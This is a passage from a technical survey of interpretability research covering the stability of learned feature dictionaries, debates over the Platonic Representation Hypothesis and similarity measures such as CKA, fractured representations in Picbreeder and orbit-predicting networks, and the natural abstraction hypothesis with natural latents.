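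Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two dictionaries will converge on the same features as the data grows. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries have the same features, apart from their order. The three arrows violate this condition because a second set does equally well. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence in the parts of a network where several equally good descriptions cause the instability.

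### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the fact that the encoder and decoder can vary separately. For instance, if training doubles a feature's strength in the encoder and halves the length of its decoder vector, the rebuilt activations stay the same. Linking the two parts more closely significantly improved agreement between seeds for both the ReLU and TopK versions.

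Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many dictionaries and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, so the recurring features are enough to do much of what a dictionary does.

Greater stability can also be misleading. *Aligned Training* argues that an earlier method, which ties features to examples in the data, seemed stable only because its dictionaries had the same starting point. Single neurons are perfectly stable, since everyone who examines the same network finds the same ones, but many have several unrelated meanings.

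Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses. On this view, the share of Maia-3's features that people can describe might change if the dictionary had a different seed or size. The result of the intervention in Leela's network depends less on the choice of dictionary. Copying the rook feature to h7 lowered the probability of mate, and that result would hold even if another dictionary had no such feature.

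## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Even two dictionaries for the same network can contain different features, so matching features one by one between two networks is hard. Most researchers instead compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network, and summarize the comparison as a single score of representational similarity. The networks don't need matching neurons or layers of the same size for this.

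Some networks seem to share features. Charts of the concepts that could be read from AlphaZero's network were much the same across two training runs, and networks that classify objects and networks that classify scenes both have curve detectors. But the networks in each comparison had similar designs or similar data. A bolder hypothesis is that capable networks become alike even when their designs and data have very little in common.

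### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks represent data more and more alike as they become more capable, even when their designs, training tasks and kinds of data differ. It suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. The paper compares photographs and sentences to those shadows because both come from the same world.

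The team first compared how 78 vision networks arranged 1,000 photographs of places, and counted how many of 19 other visual tasks each network could handle. Networks that could handle many tasks arranged the photographs more like one another than networks that could handle few.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models. They gave the vision networks 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language models only the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, but the agreement was still low, at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

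### Two ways to measure agreement

Their main measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* other inputs with the most similar activations in network A, does the same for network B, and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = average over all inputs of (shared neighbours / k)

In the following invented example, each network places five inputs along a line, and *k* is 2.

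| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | 11 | 11 | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 |

The networks share 8 of 10 nearest neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. The overlap falls to 0.4 when only the nearest neighbour is counted, because A puts the dog beside the wolf and B puts it beside the cat. Both networks separate animals from vehicles, but they arrange the animals differently.

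Some overlap also arises by chance. If the two arrangements were unrelated, the expected overlap for *n* inputs would be *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 in the table. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. Their best score, 0.16, is about 16 times that, but it means that fewer than two in ten neighbours match.

A rival measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of inputs. The researcher subtracts each network's average activations and then computes the similarity of inputs *i* and *j* by multiplying their activations one by one and adding the results. If Kᵢⱼ is this similarity in one network and Lᵢⱼ is the similarity in the other, then

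CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 when the two sets of similarities are proportional. For networks with one activation, like those in the table, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.93. The gap between animals and vehicles outweighs the disagreement among the animals.

Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

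### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. The first comes from their width. With a limited number of inputs, CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and it rises with the number of dimensions along which the activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, chance alone gives a CKA of about 0.10 if each network's activations vary along 100 dimensions, and about 0.49 if they vary along 500.

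Depth can also raise the similarity score between two networks. Nobody knows in advance which of their layers correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score.

The remedy is to measure chance directly. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, and then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* above the threshold becomes

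calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and a score below it becomes zero. Imagine that a small language model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision network and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model no longer looks more like the vision network.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the original 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, which chance inflates far less, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the two kinds of network matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The team therefore proposes a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle,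 that capable networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They see little evidence that networks converge on the arrangement as a whole.

### Whether the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a measure that covers the whole collection of inputs but still ignores exact distances. It compares the networks' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the example, network A's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car, and car to bus. Network B's tree links dog to cat, cat to wolf, wolf to car, and car to bus. The trees share two of their four links (wolf to cat and car to bus), so the overlap is 0.5.

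After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of networks, and it generally rose with network size. You et al. conclude that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link, or shared pair of neighbours, counted for less if its rescaled lengths *a* and *b* in the two networks differed:

weight = exp(−|ln(a/b)| / t)

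A smaller *t* makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1, and almost zero at t = 0.01. At these settings, neighbour overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and tree overlap fell by nearly the same amount. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only shrink, but the advantage of larger networks also faded as the test became stricter. This suggests that as networks become more capable, their agreement on relations grows much more than their agreement on distances.

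A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the tree measure is less global than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Three of the four links in network A's tree are nearest-neighbour links, and only the link from cat to car connects separate groups. In the real networks, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The other links also matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models. So there is only weak evidence that agreement beyond neighbourhoods grows with ability.

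### The dispute over calibrated CKA

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that the rise in CKA was due to chance. They measured how consistently CKA with vision networks rises with model size in four families of open language models, on a scale from −1 (always falls) to 1 (always rises).

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
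| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Shi and colleagues trace the differences to the search over layers. The threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. One layer whose activations vary in many dimensions can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families.

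This weakens the case against global agreement but does not show that such agreement exists. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, contrary to the team's prediction. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few to distinguish a trend from chance.

Even the trend in neighbour overlap, which remains after calibration, can depend on a choice about data preparation that has little to do with what the networks have learned. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when the researchers capped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell without the cap.

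### Neighbours in larger collections

The original test has another weakness that calibration does not fix. Among 1,024 assorted images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two networks can agree on it simply because there is no other car to pick. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. In a collection of millions, a vision network may pick a different car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car.

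For one vision network and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs of images and captions to 0.008 among 15 million. Overlap stayed about the same only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, staying at about 1% of the inputs. Two vision networks still agreed well in the larger collection. Koepke and colleagues also found that more recent language models did not show the steady rise in agreement that Huh and colleagues had reported. They conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but organise the details within them differently, like the two networks in the invented example.

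Shi and colleagues object that the two tests measure different things, since the ten nearest of 15 million inputs are much closer together than the ten nearest of 1,024. They repeated the test with collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the collection lowered the overlap by about a third for pairs of a vision network and a language model, and by about 14% for pairs of vision networks. For pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, the drop was under 1%.

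The last figure supports Koepke and colleagues. If two networks represented the inputs in the same way, they would agree at every scale, and agreement between the Pythia models stays nearly steady. The score for image and text networks falls because a larger collection exposes finer differences, but those differences are real.

### Language models before and after an answer

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that language models' representations were similar in earlier layers but much less so in later ones. The study tested 16 models on 800 problems about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, it identified the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. In the main results, which average over all pairs of 14 of the models, similarity measured by CKA was 0.875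 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in the layers after it.

Usama and Chang infer that the models process their input alike but reason differently. The drop is large, but it may not mean that the models reason differently. The last layers of a language model prepare scores for the next word or part of a word, and each family of models divides text into its own set of parts. Two models could therefore reach an answer in the same way and still differ in their last layers.

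They also tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model to recognise correct answers was right about another model 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed 1.5% of answers on only five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. The models made little use of this information, but the directions carried little of it, since the probe barely beat guessing.

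Agreement also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the networks alone are unlikely to explain the agreement fully, because activations also depend on the test data. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.897 on problems that few models solved and 0.830 on problems that most models solved. One would expect the reverse if the models were approaching a correct picture of the world. In mathematics, however, CKA was higher on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed at it have to work similarly.

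Their most surprising result was that language models with random weights resembled one another more than trained models did. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones, and a neighbour overlap of 0.592, compared with 0.435. An untrained transformer still mixes the words of its input, and its design largely determines how, so two of them can arrange texts similarly without having learned anything.

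Shuffling the inputs corrects for the agreement that would arise between unrelated activations, but two untrained networks that receive the same text have related activations and would still pass the test. A high calibrated score for language models is therefore weak evidence of shared learning unless untrained networks score lower. This problem affects the comparison of images with captions less, because the two networks receive quite different inputs.

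The result for untrained models doesn't directly contradict Huh and colleagues, since they mostly compared trained networks of different ability. Similarity could fall early in training, as each network departs from its starting point, and rise again later. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action, such as pushing a block. The networks used the same type of predictor but received images through different pretrained vision networks. After one pass over the training data, the predictors usually agreed less than the vision networks that supplied their input. By the tenth pass, their agreement had often risen again.

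The predictor that used a ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed unlike the others. The team attributes this to architecture, but the predictors all had the same architecture. The ResNet may have supplied poorer information, since its predictor succeeded in only 26% of block-pushing trials, compared with 90% for the best.

### Exchanging parts between networks

Joining two networks tests more directly whether their representations are compatible. In model stitching, the researcher runs an input through the first layers of one network, converts the activations with a small trained adapter, and passes them to the later layers of another. If the combined network works well, the second network can use what the first has computed.

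According to Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that stitching layers from one network to another works for image classifiers trained on different collections of photographs, and that early layers are easier to exchange than late ones. Stitching preserved most of the ability to plan for several pairs of the scene-predicting networks.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations, as well as whether their representations are similar. Neighbour overlap and CKA measure only similarity. However, a powerful adapter between the networks may compute what the first network did not provide, just as a complex map can make any program fit any network. A simple adapter therefore gives better evidence.

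### Agreement without a human concept

Two networks can learn similar features that match no human concept. Two runs of AlphaZero might both learn an idea that no chess player has, and their similarity score would be just as high as if they had both learned king safety. The score is computed without human labels, so we can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

A high score also doesn't show that two networks share any particular feature. For example, one chess network might have two activations, material balance and danger to the king, while another has only material balance. If the two quantities are independent and material balance has three times the standard deviation of king danger, CKA between the networks is 0.994. The score is this high because most of the variation comes from material balance, even though the second network has no information about king danger.

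Two networks can also get a perfect similarity score when their individual neurons represent different things. A third network might have one neuron for the sum of material and king danger and another for their difference, each divided by √2. The distances between positions are exactly the same as in the first network, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1. But a researcher who had labelled the first network's neurons could not apply those labels to the third network's neurons, and would have to find the directions for the two concepts again.

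Usama and Chang suggest that findings about how models process input should carry over between designs, because CKA is high in those layers. The example shows why high CKA doesn't guarantee that any particular finding will carry over. Evidence about individual features is more useful. Dravid and colleagues, cited by Huh and colleagues, found neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision networks, and called them Rosetta neurons. A researcher who understands one such neuron can predict when its counterparts will be active, but would still have to intervene on them to show that the other networks use them in the same way.

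If one of the networks is trained on text, shared structure can sometimes be used to name what the other represents. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched groups of images to category names without any labelled examples, using only the similarities among the images and among the names. Their method classified 51.1% of images correctly in a set with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. It works for broad categories, such as kinds of animals and vehicles, on which image and text networks agree best. Results from larger collections give little reason to expect it to work for fine distinctions.

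### What a shared representation is about

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection, which would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base it on a problem that Jerry Fodor described in 1987. If a pattern of activity occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, it seems to represent dogs. But in poor light, a horse may cause the same pattern. Either the pattern represents dogs and the animal has made a mistake, or it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and there is no mistake. Knowing what causes the pattern doesn't settle which description is right.

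Comparing two networks also doesn't show whether a feature represents dogs and responds to badly lit horses by mistake, or represents "dog or badly lit horse". If both networks respond to dogs and to badly lit horses, both descriptions fit both networks. Landau and Keren connect this problem with the chance similarities that Gröger and colleagues found, but the two problems are separate. Calibration can remove chance similarities, but it can't resolve this ambiguity, which remains even when the networks really do agree.

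One reply in philosophy is that a state represents what its function is to indicate. A pattern that exists to help an animal respond to dogs represents dogs, so it is wrong when a horse triggers it. For a network, which has no evolutionary history, Landau and Keren suggest looking at how training has shaped a feature's role and how later parts of the network use it. This requires interventions like those that showed how Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, so a similarity score, which involves no intervention, is not enough.

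Agreement between networks may also reflect the data as much as reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained networks share much of their structure, but reject the conclusion that this structure is a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead come from the methods that produce the activations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. Photographs and captions both record what people thought worth recording, so networks trained on them could agree because of those choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since researchers often try to build systems that resemble human reasoning.

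## Correct outputs from differently organised features

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it from different features. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. The other learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.

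### Two networks that draw one skull

Each network draws a picture one pixel at a time. It receives the pixel's horizontal position *x*, its vertical position *y* and its distance from the centre, and it outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. These pixel positions are the only inputs, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input.

Researchers can view each hidden neuron as an image by recording its activation at every pixel and colouring the pixel to match. A neuron that computes the distance from the vertical midline would appear as a pale stripe that darkens towards both edges. A chess network has far too many possible inputs to be viewed this way.

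A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site randomly changed the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and showed the next 15. Users could publish a picture for others to develop further, and the site set no target.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull image. The resulting image looks identical to the original.

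### What a programmer would have written

A programmer who wanted to draw a face would probably compute the distance from the midline once and use it for both sides:

u = |x|

eyes: dark where (u − 0.4)² + (y − 0.2)² < r²

The mouth would have its own variable for its height. Another program could draw the same eyes with separate code for each:

left eye: dark where (x + 0.4)² + (y − 0.2)² < r₁²

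right eye: dark where (x − 0.4)² + (y − 0.2)² < r₂²

If *r*, *r₁* and *r₂* are all 0.15, the pictures are identical. But increasing *r* enlarges both eyes, while increasing *r₁* enlarges only one.

The first program has what Kumar and colleagues call a unified factored representation. It is unified because the program uses one variable for both sides, and factored because the eyes and mouth have separate controls. A fractured entangled representation is fractured because the same regularity appears in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The second program is fractured, and would also be entangled if *r₁* changed the height of the mouth.

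The evolved network resembles the first program. Its neurons' pictures are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the pictures aren't symmetrical until the output layer. The 12 layers before it contain many irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

Changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture shows the same contrast. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the copy, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they printed, but also published the results for every weight. They found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained copy a change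 in the apple's size also alters the stem.

A probe might miss this difference. Suppose *x* is the signed distance from the midline, and one neuron computes max(0, *x*) while another computes max(0, −*x*). Their sum is |*x*|, so a linear probe can recover the distance perfectly. But if later layers use the first neuron to draw the right side and the second to draw the left, with separate weights, the network still has no shared variable for the two sides.

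### Whether the copy is really disordered

Some networks look disordered until researchers find the right variables, as with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT. The revised skull study, from October 2026, reports two checks for this possibility. In the first, the team rotated each layer's activations to line up with the directions of greatest variation. The copy's patterns became slightly tidier but remained far less orderly than the evolved network's.

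The team also changed weights along random directions, so that the test didn't depend on which neurons or directions they chose to examine. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the copy didn't. These checks make it unlikely that a simple rotation would reveal tidy features in the copy, though they don't rule out a more complicated rearrangement.

The evolved networks use an unusual mixture of neurons, including some that compute sines and cosines. The revised version reports that gradient descent also produced disordered features in networks containing only ReLU neurons, the standard kind.

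### One picture and many selectors

Training a network on a single picture does little to encourage a separate control for the mouth, because the picture shows the mouth in only one position. Kumar and colleagues reply that the evolved network also lacked a large set of examples, yet it developed such controls.

However, the evolved network was probably selected partly for keeping its pictures coherent when a weight changes. Each generation consisted of slightly altered copies of earlier networks, and changing one weight is a similar alteration. A network whose altered copies produced incoherent pictures would have given users few worth choosing, whereas the network trained to copy the final picture was rewarded only for accuracy.

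Kumar and colleagues also stress the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, before the picture resembled a skull, and later changes built on it. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley set Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets for the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, with no people to guide it. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the originals' tidy features.

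People may have selected for legibility without meaning to, since they tend to like symmetrical pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with AI agents that can interpret images. As on the original site, the agents chose among 15 pictures at a time and had no target. Sakana AI's summary of the study, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, reports that a skull the agents evolved changed smoothly when the researchers altered its network. The network's features were less fractured than those from gradient descent but less cleanly separated than those from human selection.

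This evidence comes from a single skull, and the agents' choices still reflect human taste because they learned from pictures and text that people made. The agents also explored differently from people. Earle and colleagues trace one human-bred car back through a frog, an eye and a face, while a car the agents bred came from a hood ornament, a dashboard and a car seat. If the order of discovery matters as much as Kumar and colleagues think, the agents' smaller steps might help explain the less tidy skull.

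### Tidier features from gradient descent

Gradient descent sometimes produces orderly features. Networks trained for long enough on modular addition arrange the numbers around circles. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), which uses the Picbreeder networks for comparison, reports that features with a single meaning emerge within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities.

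Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They added a second network that learns to compress the first network's activations and rebuild them. They trained the first network both to do its task and to produce activations that the second can rebuild accurately. This objective favours regular patterns because they are easier to compress. A network trained this way on the Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular features than an ordinary copy, with no people or agents selecting pictures.

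The team also tested a transformer on division modulo 97. In one ordinary run, the transformer fitted its training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve nearly all the others. With the second network, transformers typically needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting those used to train the second network. Still, the result suggests that regular features help a network generalise, which the butterfly can't show because a single picture contains no new problems. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this study and the skull study, so an independent replication would be useful.

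### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity:

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm₁m₂*/*r*². Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant.

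A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict motion in 10 million simulated solar systems. For each system, it received the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted the next positions. Its r² on new systems was above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating the last position is already a good guess, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that guess.

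The team then trained the transformer further to predict the strength of the force on a planet, using examples from thousands of systems. A program searched for the formula that best matched the transformer's predictions, once for each of five random samples.

| Sample | Best formula for the predicted force, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
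| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas do not depend on distance, and their values can vary only between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits covered distances from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true force on a given planet is 19,600 times as strong at the nearer distance as at the farther one. When the team gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

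Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on separate rules of thumb and applies a different law to each sample. The evidence for different laws is weak, because all five samples came from the same retrained network. If the network's predictions were simply poor, the search could fit a different odd formula to the errors in each sample.

The task was also harder for the transformer than for the comparison model. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but also needs more force to change its motion. The transformer therefore couldn't work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training examples. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be worked out from their motion. The search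 still returned a wrong law, m₁/eʳ.

### What the orbital test measures

The test measures what a network learns easily from a few new examples, which may differ from what its activations contain. Vafa and colleagues' results for Othello show the difference. They trained networks further on arbitrary labels for boards and checked whether two games that reach the same board got the same prediction. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of an untrained one. But its knowledge of the game clearly helped when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, which also depends on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

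Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with orbits to the way the transformer receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so those for neighbouring intervals were unrelated. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the lists with an r² of only about 0.86. With positions this imprecise, the network can't easily compute the distances that Newton's law requires.

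Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make them more stable. With a long record of past positions, the transformers fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler would have done. When they could use only the most recent positions, they represented forces instead.

A short record can be enough because Newton's laws need only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt,

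next ≈ 2·now − before − GM·now·Δt² / r³

where *M* is the sun's mass and the sun is at (0, 0). The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.1, and the planet has moved from (0.995, −0.1) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.005, 0.1). The pull subtracts 0.01 from the first coordinate, giving (0.995, 0.1), which lies on a circular orbit.

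Kepler's and Newton's methods both predict a planet's path, and a programmer could write either one. So a network that lacks Newton's variables may have learned another procedure that people understand. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and they already knew that restricting the network to a short record would suit Newton's law. Researchers who study an unknown process may not know which restriction to impose.

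### Evidence from large models

No language model has an evolved counterpart with the same outputs, so Kumar and colleagues look for inconsistent behaviour instead. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed each time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence, and it could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

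These tests are small and the models are old. The errors may also have other causes. For example, a model biased towards grammatical sentences could change the wrong words even if it identifies positions in the same way for words and numbers. And GPT-4's correct sums don't show that it has one shared procedure for adding, just as the correct picture of the copied skull doesn't show that its network represents symmetry.

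Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values were. The models' estimates of the missing values were mostly poor, and none matched Newton's law. Language models learn about gravity from text, so these models may represent the law but have failed to recognise that it applied.

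Studies of large models' activations provide some evidence of shared features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models can learn general procedures that they reuse. Its example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which detects when a line is about to end by comparing the number of characters so far with the line's length. *What, Where, and How* (2026) cites research in which multilingual models used the same components for grammar that languages share, and separate ones for grammar specific to one language. This is closer to a program that uses one variable for both eyes than to one with separate code for each. But grammar appears throughout the training text, and Kumar and colleagues expect the most disorder where examples are scarce, as in new areas of science.

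## The argument that good learners must share our concepts

The skull and orbit experiments show that a network can give correct outputs without the features a person would have chosen. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, such cases should be unusual. John Wentworth proposed the hypothesis in 2021 as part of his work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It has three premises:

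- Most physical systems allow compact summaries, which contain nearly everything about the system that matters for predicting distant things.
- Many kinds of learner find these summaries if they have to predict well with limited resources.
- Human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind.

If all three are true, a capable network should contain features that people can understand, whatever its design.

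### Summaries that work at a distance

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all that's needed to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a closed box of gas, each collision between particles magnifies any small error in an estimate of their positions, so the starting positions soon become useless for predicting where one particle will be. The total energy doesn't change, so it stays useful. Even a far more intelligent observer couldn't improve on it much without measuring and simulating every particle almost perfectly.

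One objection is that the right summary depends on what the observer wants to know. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, raised this with Wentworth, using pressure as an example. Pressure matters to someone who wants to know whether a tank will burst, but predicting how the gas smells requires knowing its chemical composition. *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses similar issues.

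The first premise survives this objection if the world determines the best summary for each question. But learners will then share concepts only when the questions they must answer overlap. For example, a chess network trained only to list legal moves must detect checks and pins but does not need a general measure of king danger.

### Natural latents and the biased coin

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the connection between the parts with different hidden variables, called latents. The theorem gives the conditions under which Bob's latent must determine Alice's, whichever latent he uses.

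Alice's latent Λ has to meet two conditions, which make it a natural latent:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice draws a coin at random and tosses it ten times (X₁), then ten more times (X₂). The table compares three latents she could use.

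| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Which coin she drew | Yes, because the tosses of a known coin are independent | Almost, because seven heads in ten make one coin 6,561 times as likely as the other |
| The exact results of the first ten tosses | Yes, because X₁ then has nothing left to add | No, because the second ten tosses don't reveal the first ten |
| A constant that is always 0 | No, because nine heads in X₁ make heads more likely in X₂ | Yes, because there is nothing to determine |

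Only the identity of the coin meets both conditions, and it meets the second approximately.

Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation. When the conditions hold exactly, his latent determines Alice's. For any given value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both always equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's.

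The converse is also true. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. If every latent Bob could use must determine Alice's, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell also worked out an approximate case. A coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Carol tosses it in two batches of 1,000. One batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the other. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin, and most of it comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits. The more common side is not a natural latent. It fails mediation because 900 heads in the first batch predict more heads in the second than 510 do.

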